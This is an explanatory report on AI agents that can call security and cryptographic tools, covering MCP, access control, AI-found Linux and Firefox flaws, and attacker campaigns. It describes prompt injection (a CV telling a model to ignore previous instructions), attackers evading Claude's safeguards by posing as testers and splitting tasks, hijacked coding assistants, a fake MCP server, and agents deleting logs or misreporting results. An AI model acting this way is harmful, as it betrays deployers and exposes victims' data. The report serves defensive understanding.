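# AI agents with access to cryptographic and security tools: risks, access controls and policy

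## What are these tools, and what changes when an AI agent can call them?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools. A language model on its own only produces text, so developers add software that carries out some of that text as actions. *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, a note from the US standards institute NIST, describes this as the leading design for agents today. The tools may be everyday ones, such as web search or a calendar. They may also be the tools that security staff and attackers use, or those that protect an organisation's cryptographic keys and money.

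Security tools fall into five groups by what they do. Some help find vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that let someone do what its owner did not intend. A scanner compares code or a running system with a catalogue of known weaknesses, a fuzzer feeds a program large amounts of malformed input and records what makes it crash, and a debugger pauses a running program so the user can inspect its memory. Other tools are used to build or run exploits, which are working code or procedures that take advantage of a vulnerability. Security staff build exploits for penetration tests, which are attacks on a system carried out with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

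The next group of tools holds and uses secrets. A password store provides credentials, which are the passwords, tokens or keys that prove the right to use a system. A signing service uses a signing key, a secret number that produces signatures others can check but not forge. A computer can check such a signature to confirm that a software update really comes from its maker. Encryption tools make data unreadable to anyone without the key, and decryption tools reverse this. Finally, a cryptocurrency wallet is essentially a signing key with software around it, and anyone who can use the key can spend the funds.

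Most of these tools are dual-use, meaning they can be used to protect systems or to attack them. A scanner produces the same list of vulnerabilities whether the network's owner or an intruder runs it. Encrypting a backup to keep it private is the same operation an extortionist performs on a victim's files.

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) instead divides tools by their effect on the world. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. A scanner that only reads code is a perception tool, and a wallet is an action tool. Stein collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools and estimated, from download counts for some of them, that action tools grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Download counts don't show whether agents called the tools, so the figures may mostly reflect what developers were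 trying out.

General-purpose tools can span the five groups. An agent that can run any command on a computer can install a scanner, start an encryption program or open a wallet, even if its list of tools names none of them. Open-ended tools, which include web browsers, made up 14% of Stein's collection but 45% of the downloads. A count of tools labelled "security" would therefore understate what agents can access.

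### How a tool call works

A tool call is a structured request that a model makes to have other software do something. The main standard for such calls is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI developer Anthropic released in November 2024. In MCP, the host is the application that contains the model, the client is the part of the host that handles connections, and one or more servers are small programs that offer tools.

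Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the weather in New York. The client first requests a list of tools from each server. The server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a specification of its inputs. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) explains that the names and descriptions then go into the text that the model reads. In this example, that text includes the user's question and the description of a tool that takes a city and returns the weather, so the model writes a request with the tool's name and the input "New York".

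The request is still only text, so nothing has happened outside the model. The client wraps the request in a standard message and sends it to the server, which checks the input and runs the function. The server returns the result, 72°F and partly cloudy, which is added to the text the model reads. The model then writes an answer or makes another call. If a call fails, the server can return an explanation so the model can correct the input and try again.

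Signing a software release or paying an invoice can work the same way. The server carries out the action with whatever credentials its operator gave it, and the model may never receive the key or password.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines the message format, how clients discover tools and how tools' inputs are described. It also lets a server pause a call to ask the user for confirmation, or show a shorter list of tools to a caller with fewer permissions. Under the specification, servers must validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls, while clients should ask users to confirm sensitive operations and should keep logs. But the MCP project concedes in its overview of the standard that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

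This leaves much to the deployer, the person or organisation that sets up the agent. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), published in May, lists some of these tasks: tying a session to an identity, deciding who may do what, approving actions and keeping usable records. The agency warns that many deployments omit authentication entirely, and that a server a user has already approved can often change what it does without asking again. A revision of MCP followed in July. Its release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describe stricter checks on where credentials come from, and a change that puts the tool's name in the outer part of each message, so that a gateway can allow or refuse a call without opening the rest. These changes make access control easier to build, but someone still has to decide on the rules and apply them.

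Servers can also label their tools, for example as read-only or destructive. In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project warns that these labels guarantee little, because a server can mark a tool as read-only and still delete the user's files. The project adds that no label on a single tool can capture the risk of combining tools. A tool that searches email is fairly safe by itself, but much less safe in a session where the agent also reads web pages written by strangers and can send messages out.

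### Capability, access and authority

How useful or dangerous an agent is depends on its capability, access and authority. People often confuse these, but each can change independently of the others. Capability is what the model can do, such as recognising a subtle flaw in code. Access is the set of tools it can reach. Authority is what the credentials and permissions behind those tools allow them to do.

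Suppose a company replaces GPT-4, a model from 2023, with a newer model in its customer service agent. According to Stein, agents on older models typically handle simple requests without keeping track of earlier steps, while newer models can keep a long task on course. The agent is now more capable, but it has the same tools, and the accounts behind those tools have the same permissions.

Access can change independently too. In another of Stein's examples, ChatGPT cannot open a user's Google Drive unless the user enables a dedicated Drive tool or provides another route, such as a browser and the login details. Enabling the Drive tool changes neither the model's abilities nor the account's rights over the files. Access is not enough by itself, because an agent with a browser but no login details cannot get past the sign-in page.

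A case involving GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, shows how an agent's authority affects risk, separately from its model and tools. The NSA describes how users of GitHub's MCP tools gave them blanket permission to act on the user's behalf in both public and private projects. A malicious or compromised tool could then read private code and publish it. If a user had limited the permission to one public project, the same model with the same tools could not have reached the private code.

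The distinction matters partly because different people control capability, tools and authority. The model's developer has the most influence over capability, the deployer chooses the tools, and the owner of an account or key decides what authority to give the agent. It also matters because evidence that a model is bad at writing exploits is of very little use in judging the risk of letting it pay invoices.

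In practice, the boundaries are not firm. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, treat tools and access to sensitive data as separate dimensions of an agent's design, but caution that real implementations can make them depend on each other. A capable model that can run code may be able to write a tool it was not given. Access can also give an agent authority. Many deployments keep secret keys in ordinary files, and Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, note that any tool the agent can call may then be able to read the keys.

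### What is different about an agent as the caller

People and conventional programs used security tools long before agents existed. A conventional program mostly follows steps a programmer set in advance, but Kim and colleagues point out that an agent can choose its steps as it goes, depending on the task and what it reads. It often reads text from people its owner has no reason to trust.

This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone places text in material that an agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a harmless example. A recruiter asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate uses a hidden line in their CV to tell the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview,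 and the model does so.

Older software has a similar problem, in which a database runs text typed into a web form as a command. Programmers can fix that problem because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can make an attack harder by training the model to give less weight to instructions inside documents, or by marking the documents as data. But David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate the database problem.

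The CV also illustrates the confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. The candidate had no authority to approve anyone for interview, but the recruiter's system did and used it on the candidate's behalf. Prompt injection is one way to cause this, but a request with no hidden text can also do it. ASD's ACSC (the Australian government's cyber security centre) and five partner agencies give the example of an agent that installs software patches. An employee outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs, which record traffic in and out of the network. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

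The organisation in that example had given the agent write access to nearly everything on its computers, when installing patches required much less. Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the permissions its present task needs. It does not make an agent any harder to fool, but it limits what a fooled agent can do. (How to design such permissions is a large question in its own right.)

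Susceptibility to deception doesn't fully distinguish agents from people, who also fall for fraudulent emails. Speed and number matter too. An agent can make many calls before a supervisor has looked at the first, and a company can run many copies of it. A conventional program is just as fast and as easy to copy, but its range of behaviour is narrower. Human staff usually don't all make the same mistake at the same time, but Stein argues that agents built on the same model are likely to share its faults, so a single bad update could cause failures in many places at once. Stein describes the risks from large-scale deployment like this as mostly theoretical so far.

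An agent may also misread its task with no outsider involved. In another example from ASD's ACSC and its partners, an agent told to keep a server running as much as possible might turn off security updates because they require restarts. Smaller errors can do as much harm. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, describes how a model that misunderstands a tool's inputs could send sensitive data to a public log. The filters that developers put on a model's text offer little protection here because they check the words of a request but not what the tool will do with them.

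The risk of letting an agent call these tools depends on whether someone can undo the result. An agent that misreads a file can read it again, but a cryptocurrency transfer is generally final. Stein cites incidents in which agents deleted live databases and exposed patient records. The owner of a signing key can announce that a signed release is bad, but this does not remove it from computers that have already installed it.

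### An example: an agent that maintains a software library

An agent might maintain an open-source library, a package of code that anyone may read and that other programmers build into their products. When a user reports a possible security flaw, the agent reads the report, scans the code, writes a patch and asks for the new release to be signed. The tools involved and the authority behind them might be as follows.

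| Step | Tool | Authority it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Read the bug report and the code | Repository reader | Permission to read, which for an open-source project everyone has |
| Look for the flaw | Scanner | Permission to run a scan on the project's own code |
| Write the patch | File editor | Permission to change a working copy |
| Test the patch | Test runner | Permission to run code on a test machine |
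| Add the patch to the library | Repository service | A credential for changing the official version of the code |
| Request a signature on the release | Signing service | Permission to have the project's signing key used |

The first step needs no special authority, but the last relies on the trust of everyone who installs the library. The same agent carries out both, and it began by reading text from a stranger. Under least privilege, the agent could not change the official code while it was still scanning, or request a signature until a release was ready.

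The project can keep the signing key in a hardware keystore instead of giving it to the agent. This device uses the key on request without releasing it, so an attacker cannot trick the agent into giving the key away. However, Sambrook and Sovio observe that the keystore cannot distinguish a request the maintainer wanted from one prompted by text in a bug report if both come through a valid session. If a person has already reviewed an exact patch, software in front of the keystore can check that the agent is submitting only that patch. If the maintainer asked the agent to find and fix the problem by itself, there was no patch to approve when the work began, so Sambrook and Sovio's design falls back on human approval before signing.

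## How much do security tools add to a model's ability to find and exploit flaws?

A language model can find a vulnerability just by reading code. Tools matter more afterwards, when the model has to show that the flaw is real, build an exploit or test a patch. It is hard to say exactly how much tools add, because the main published tests compare models that all have the same tools.

### What tools contribute at each stage

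In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), the security researcher Sean Heelan describes using OpenAI's o3 model, without any tools, to find an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system). The model read about 12,000 lines of code that Heelan had chosen, and a person then checked its answer. It was not reliable. Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel* reports that o3 found another flaw, which Heelan already knew about, in only 8 of 100 runs.

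Tools let agents search far more code. In October 2026 OpenAI ran a group of agents on the Linux kernel, which has more than 40 million lines, using a model it released the next month as GPT-6 Cyber. According to Spider's Web's *AI zrobiła audyt Linuksa. Znalazła 948 dziur* (2026), one set of agents picked out about 2.8 million security-relevant lines that an ordinary user could reach. A second set read those lines and listed 2,308 possible flaws in 12 hours. Agents don't necessarily need conventional security tools for this. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes an earlier agent that reads code and writes its own tests without relying on fuzzing.

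The next stage is to confirm that the possible flaws are real by triggering them. In the Linux run, the agents wrote a small test program for each possible flaw and ran it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer kept apart from real ones. A memory-error detector there raised an alert when code used memory it shouldn't. If a test failed, the agent read the output, changed the test and tried again. The agents reproduced 1,724 of the 2,308 flaws, or about 75%, in 30 hours.

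Spider's Web reports that the model's analysis was wrong in only 3.1% of the cases the agents could not reproduce. Some of the others needed permissions that an ordinary user doesn't have, or conditions that the agents couldn't recreate in time. If OpenAI's figures are right, the tools mostly confirmed analysis that was already sound. This confirmation was still valuable because OpenAI considered the list too long for its researchers to check by hand.

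Exploiting a flaw is usually harder than confirming it, because a flaw that crashes a program may not give an attacker any control over the program. An agent can use a debugger to study the crash and a test machine to see whether its exploit works. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that the agents built 1,169 exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of a machine with standard protections. Some of these used the same flaw, so OpenAI counted 948 distinct vulnerabilities.

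Feedback from a tool can also mislead. Human reviewers found that 20 of an early batch of 200 successful exploits had gained full control through a flaw other than the one OpenAI had assigned. The test machine had correctly shown that the agent was in control, but not which flaw it had used. OpenAI then added a separate check that each exploit used the assigned flaw.

Tools don't make up for poor judgement either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model released in July, investigated browsers and other widely used software for days at a time. It had the source code and could pursue many leads in parallel. It found promising flaws but never produced a complete exploit. OpenAI attributes this failure mainly to the model's decisions about which leads deserved more work and how to turn a crash into something it could control.

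After an agent writes a patch, it can rerun the original test to see whether the flaw is gone. For the Linux patches, OpenAI also told the model to run automated checks and look for related flaws, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. Such checks may miss side effects, and Mediafax's *Studiu OpenAI. Un sistem de inteligență artificială identifică aproape 1.000 de vulnerabilități* notes that some patches may need changes to avoid slowing the system or breaking other components. Tools can also automate the last stage, installing the patch on the affected computers, but the computers' owners still decide when that happens.

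### Separating the tools from the model

A clean experiment would test one model on the same targets with and without tools, allowing the same time and money each time. OpenAI's work on Linux instead kept the test system the same and changed the model. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 flaws, compared with 948 for GPT-6 Cyber.

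GPT-6 Cyber's run also cost more, at about $1.21 million against $513,690 for the earlier run in July, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*. Even so, the cost per exploited flaw fell from about $3,100 to about $1,280. When the tools stay the same, the choice of model evidently matters a great deal.

The tools still matter, because without a machine to run code on, neither model could have shown that any exploit worked. The effects of skill and tools seem to multiply more than they add, so there is probably no good way to say what share of the 948 exploits came from the tools. Heelan's experiment doesn't settle the question, because o3 was a much older model reading a small part of the kernel.

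If an agent's debugger and test machines are taken away, a capable model can still spot flaws in code it can read, but it will have much more trouble telling which of its guesses are right.

### What the benchmarks measure

Developers track progress with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with fixed content and scoring rules. Different benchmarks cover different stages of finding and exploiting flaws. Most of the scores below come from OpenAI's tests of its own models. They appear in the system card, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) and Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives the score for Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, ran the network simulation.

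| Test | What the agent has to do | Results |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce known flaws in software | GPT-5.5-Cyber 85.6%, Claude Mythos 5 83.8%, GPT-5.5 81.8% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find and trigger flaws in large programs, given limited hints | GPT-5.5-Cyber 69.8%, GPT-5.5 63.1% |
| ExploitGym, June 2026 | Turn known flaws into working exploits | GPT-5.5-Cyber 39.5%, GPT-5.5 25.95% |
| ExploitGym, November 2026 | As above | GPT-6 Cyber 48.5%, GPT-5.6 Cyber 32.1% |
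| The Last Ones (AISI) | Complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | GPT-5.6 Sol 7 of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 2 of 10 |

CyberGym mostly tests whether an agent can confirm a flaw, and the leading models' scores are now so close that it barely distinguishes them. ExploitGym is more informative about attacks. It contains 869 known flaws in C and C++ programs, the Linux kernel and V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent must then write an exploit that retrieves a secret from a remote machine, and a second AI agent checks that the exploit used the intended flaw. The first agent gets no credit for partial progress. Because it starts with a confirmed flaw, a high score is not evidence that it could have found the flaw itself.

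The June and November scores on ExploitGym aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Cyber scored lower than the older GPT-5.5-Cyber, more likely because the settings differed than because the newer model was worse. The system card plots scores against the amount of text a model produces, with separate time limits of two and six hours, so one model can have several scores. It is safer to compare only models that OpenAI tested together.

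AISI's simulation tests whether an agent can connect many steps into one attack. Ten attempts per model is a small sample, but the gap between seven successes and two is large. According to OpenAI, AISI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security if it was already inside the network and someone had directed it to attack. AISI also cautioned that real networks are larger and more complex than its simulations.

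### Results against well-defended targets

Models do worse against strong defences. In another of AISI's simulated networks, every machine runs antivirus software and some older, weaker features are switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts on this network, but never finished.

The security lab Irregular tests models on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra completed 86 of 226 tasks, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used products. But it completed none of the tasks in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In one case, Astra broke into the part of a common browser that runs JavaScript, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox, which normally confines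 such an attack. Astra was also no better than its predecessor at avoiding detection, succeeding about half the time.

Irregular assessed Astra, so the limits it found may not apply to GPT-6 Cyber, a later model that OpenAI trained specifically for security work. Help Net Security reports that agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models combined several flaws to escape from isolated virtual environments in controlled tests. Mediafax reports that OpenAI's system, run against a version of Linux with extra protections, found 21 flaws that gave administrator rights. The run took 112 hours and cost about $33,000.

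OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as "Critical", the top level of its risk framework. A model can reach this level by developing working exploits for many hardened, critical systems without human help, or by carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. This rating is hard to reconcile with a claim that strong defences still stop the best models. However, nearly all the evidence about GPT-6 Cyber comes from OpenAI and its partners, and Irregular and OpenAI may define "hardened" differently.

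### Flaws found in real software

The largest reported count of vulnerabilities comes from Project Glasswing, in which partner organisations used Anthropic's Claude Mythos models to search their own systems. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* reports that they found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software up to October. More than 33,000 of the combined total have so far been rated critical or high severity.

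The Glasswing figure is less reliable than it looks. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the data came from a survey of only some partners. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, but the partners who supplied data may be those who found the most flaws. They may also have used different standards for counting a flaw as verified. The total also doesn't show how many of the flaws they found have been fixed.

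Far fewer flaws can be traced in public. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a firm that tracks vulnerabilities, examined 300 flaws credited to Anthropic or Glasswing and found that attackers had exploited only two. Most of the flaws may be of little use to attackers, or owners may have fixed them before anyone else noticed.

Firefox gives a better view of what happens after discovery, because its developer, Mozilla, assessed the flaws itself. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the browser, which Mozilla had already searched with several generations of AI models. Mozilla classed all 81 as high severity. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* reports that Mozilla had fixed more than 60 of them by early November.

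OpenAI produced both exploits and patches in its work on the 948 Linux flaws, according to Help Net Security, though press accounts differ on this. By OpenAI's own figures, when it finished its ten-day analysis, the official kernel contained fixes for 61 of the flaws, 43 had patches waiting for inclusion, and 299 were under public discussion. These figures don't support a claim, repeated by The Vanguard USA, that the software's owners had patched everything OpenAI reported.

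Other people seem to have already found many of the flaws OpenAI found, so those 61 fixes probably don't show how fast the Linux developers responded to OpenAI. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports 588 previously unknown flaws, which is exactly the number left after subtracting the 61 fixed flaws and the 299 under discussion. OpenAI has since sent the developers 304 critical findings with proposed patches.

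Software maintainers, the people responsible for a project's code, have independently confirmed a smaller set of findings. OpenAI describes a November report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and CERT-EU, which helps protect EU institutions. The two bodies used models from OpenAI and others to review 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 possible issues and confirmed 95% of them. This rate covers only the issues they assessed, so it may overstate the models' accuracy if someone had already removed the weaker reports. ENISA also used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software used by EU institutions, and all four now have fixes.

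### Why patching is slower

OpenAI wrote in June that the bottleneck in security work had moved from finding vulnerabilities to patching them. It had just started Patch the Planet, a programme that pays security researchers to help open-source maintainers. In its first five days, the programme found hundreds of issues for review, while projects accepted dozens of patches.

Part of the reason is that agents can search in parallel, but their reports all go to the same few people. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the code added in a year. These developers have to check whether a report is genuine, discard duplicates, and make sure a fix doesn't break anything. daily.dev's *Claude Code used to find remotely exploitable Linux kernel vulnerability*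 reports that the kernel's security mailing list went from receiving two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day.

Better reports reduce this work. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a system that the security firm Trail of Bits built as part of the project. It searches for variants of known vulnerabilities, removes duplicates and likely false alarms, and passes the strongest cases to engineers for confirmation. Agents can also write patches, but people still need to review them. The Hacker News cites findings by the security companies 1Password and Veracode that AI-written patches can introduce new risks. OpenAI's researchers reviewed every Linux exploit and patch before sending it on, starting with the most serious flaws, as the Linux community had suggested.

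Patching goes faster when the people who find a flaw also control the code. Codex Security, an OpenAI product that developers run on their own software, had scanned more than 30,000 codebases by June. Human reviewers had marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed. An automatic check counted more than 500,000 as fixed, though the reliability of that figure depends on the check's accuracy.

Deploying a fix adds further delay. Mozilla can send a new version of Firefox straight to its users, but a fix to the Linux kernel usually has to go through the companies that build Linux into phones, servers and other products, and then the owners have to install it.

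Linux developers may be catching up. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* quotes Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, as writing on 8 November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". But across the industry, monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures cited by ENTER.CO.

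Publishing a flaw lets owners protect themselves, but it also helps attackers. Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars* reports that OpenAI expects even less capable models may be able to build exploits once a flaw is public. The danger is therefore greatest for computers whose owners are slow to update. OpenAI advises treating anyone who has an ordinary account on an unpatched system, and the resources to run such models, as if they already had full control of that system.

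## How have attackers used AI agents with security tools?

Attackers have not needed the models that score highest on these benchmarks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attacks between December 2025 and August 2026 that used the company's widely available Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models.

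Attackers can get access to an AI agent in three ways. They can use a model that its developer hosts and lie about the purpose of the work. They can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, and then run it. They can also hijack an agent that a company has set up and given access to its systems.

### Lying to a hosted model

When attackers use a hosted model, every request passes through the developer's computers, so the developer can notice suspicious patterns, block requests and close accounts. The target can also notice and stop the attack, but it sees only activity on its own network and may not know that an agent is behind it.

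Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. To collect intelligence, the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

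The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also built software that split each attack into small tasks, so that each request looked like ordinary technical work. Dual-use tools make such requests easy to disguise. Claude called the tools through MCP. Most were open-source penetration testing programs, and the group wrote its own code mainly to connect them.

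A person chose each target. Claude then surveyed the network, looked for vulnerabilities and built exploits. A person reviewed the results before Claude used an exploit. A person also approved the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the person's part took two to ten minutes.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the number and timing of the requests, which came several times a second at the peak. People still decided whom to attack and what to steal.

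Claude also made mistakes that the attackers had to catch. It claimed to have obtained credentials that turned out not to work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside researchers had doubts about the report. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant who complained that Anthropic had not published any indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other organisations can look for in their own records. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* makes the same objection, and Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that experts questioned how autonomous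 the operation was.

Without such traces, people outside Anthropic cannot easily check the link to China, the number of intrusions or the agent's share of the work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject, and it ends its report by urging security teams to use AI for defence. It partly addressed the criticism in its 2026 report, which lists indicators for several campaigns.

### The campaigns of 2026

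Anthropic says that every class of attacker it investigated has since adopted GTG-1002's approach. Some groups built their own software for running agents, while others downloaded publicly available software. The table shows four of the campaigns.

| Attackers, as Anthropic describes them | Targets | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group (GTG-20006) | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data; over 300,000 identity records taken from one North African agency |
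| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal extortion group (GTG-50014) | Companies including software providers, an airline and an energy company | Data belonging to about 200 organisations, taken through a single software provider |
| Chinese-speaking operators, two of them university students (GTG-10007) | About 50 organisations | Student data from an education company, citizen records from a government agency, and previously unknown flaws in a security product |
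| One French-speaking political activist (GTG-50029) | 42 parties, media outlets and other organisations | Internal access to at least 14 of them |

Human involvement varied widely between attacks. In the Russian campaign, a person made each targeting decision while agents carried out parts of the intrusions. Agents also checked whether security products recognised the group's malware, and rewrote it if they did. In the breach of the software provider, agents did nearly all of the work. But more autonomy didn't necessarily mean more harm. Anthropic notes that several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a person directed every step.

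Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and says they are not typical. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined a broader set of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used Claude to develop malicious software. Only 54, or 6.5%, had used it to move from one computer to another inside a network. Most of these attackers evidently used AI more to prepare attacks than to carry them out.

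That may be changing. Guru and colleagues rated 33% of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the period and 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the percentages may not hold for all the accounts Anthropic banned.

The study also helps explain why GTG-1002 stood out. The group used 30 of the attack techniques in a standard catalogue, and dozens of the medium-risk attackers each used about as many. GTG-1002 differed because its software let Claude run the tools itself and use each result to choose the next step.

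### Running an open-weight model

If attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer never receives the requests and cannot withdraw the model. Usually only the target can notice the attack, and it has to rely on its ordinary defences. But open-weight models are generally less capable than the best hosted ones.

An attacker who uses an open-weight model through a hosting company is easier to stop than one who runs it on their own computers. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* describes LAMEHUG, malware that the Russian group Fancy Bear used against Ukrainian government bodies in mid-2025. It sent fixed requests through the hosting company Hugging Face to Qwen, an open-weight model, which returned commands for surveying the infected computer and collecting documents. Hugging Face could in principle have noticed the requests and cut off access. The requests resembled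 ordinary computer administration, so the attackers may not have needed to remove any safeguards. CrowdStrike found that LAMEHUG was not meaningfully more effective than conventional malware.

Other evidence concerns models that wrote code for attackers rather than agents that used tools. CrowdStrike thinks that a criminal group it calls Punk Spider probably used scripts generated by DeepSeek, an open-weight model, to shut down databases and destroy evidence. There is little public evidence so far of anyone running a largely autonomous campaign on an open-weight model, but outsiders would also find this kind of campaign the hardest to identify.

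### Hijacking a defender's agent

A hijacked agent already has the access its owner gave it. The owner, who can record what the agent does, has the best chance of noticing the attack. The owner can also stop it by removing permissions or revoking credentials. But the activity comes from a legitimate account, so it may look normal. The model's developer may see only a customer making requests.

According to CrowdStrike's full report, in August 2025 someone uploaded malicious packages for Nx, a system that programmers use to build software, to a public code library. When a computer ran one of these packages, the package called AI tools that the victim had already installed, such as Claude and Gemini, and used them to generate commands for stealing login credentials and cryptocurrency. This account is narrower than the one in CrowdStrike's February 2026 press release, which said that attackers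 had exploited legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations by injecting malicious prompts (CrowdStrike, 2026).

CrowdStrike responded to more than 90 customers whose systems were running this code. That count may include customers whose AI tools did not comply or who lost nothing. The tools were general-purpose command-line assistants for programmers, not specialised security agents. Such an assistant can typically use its user's permissions to run commands and read files, including any that hold passwords or keys.

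The malicious code was already running on these computers, so the attackers could have searched for credentials without AI. But because the commands came from the victim's own assistant, they weren't in the malicious code, which probably made it harder for security software to recognise. Kim and colleagues distinguish attackers who can write to an agent directly from those who can only alter material it might read. The Nx attackers could write to the agent directly, unlike attackers who hide an instruction in a web page.

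A case from 2026 is closer to ordinary prompt injection. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, who injected instructions into a system that an AI company used for automated evaluations. The attacker obtained the system's credentials, including API keys, which let software use a hosted model and charge the cost to the key's owner. The attacker used these keys for further attacks and tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in four days. The attacker was looking for access to an unreleased Claude model, but Anthropic says every attempt to reach it failed.

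Attackers can also target an agent's tools rather than the agent itself. CrowdStrike reports that in 2025 someone published an imitation of an MCP server for the email service Postmark. The imitation forwarded users' emails to an address the attacker controlled. An agent using this server could follow its user's instructions correctly and still leak the emails.

Stolen API keys make it harder to distinguish hijacking from misuse of a hosted model. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on other people's keys, mixing the campaign's requests with those of the keys' owners. The developer can still look for malicious requests, but they appear under a genuine customer's name. Rate limits offer only partial protection. SiliconANGLE describes an attack that involved nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before a rate limit took effect.

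### What AI made possible and what it made cheaper

A large enough team of skilled people could have carried out most of these attacks without AI. Anthropic says that none of the operations in its 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, fraudulent messages and flaws that owners had not patched. AI reduced the labour and time these attacks required. In one case, attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. CrowdStrike also found that AI mainly improved existing methods in 2025.

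AI agents may let one person carry out attacks that once required a large team. The activist broke into at least 14 organisations and built a search engine for stolen personal data, which Anthropic thinks would previously have taken a team. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's view is that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals.

Anthropic's conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. The two students in GTG-10007 were studying computing, and one had been an intern at a security company, so they were not beginners. CrowdStrike also found that less skilled attackers often make mistakes with AI because they can't recognise errors in its output. Anthropic based its conclusion on cases it selected as notable, which probably excludes attackers who tried the same thing and failed.

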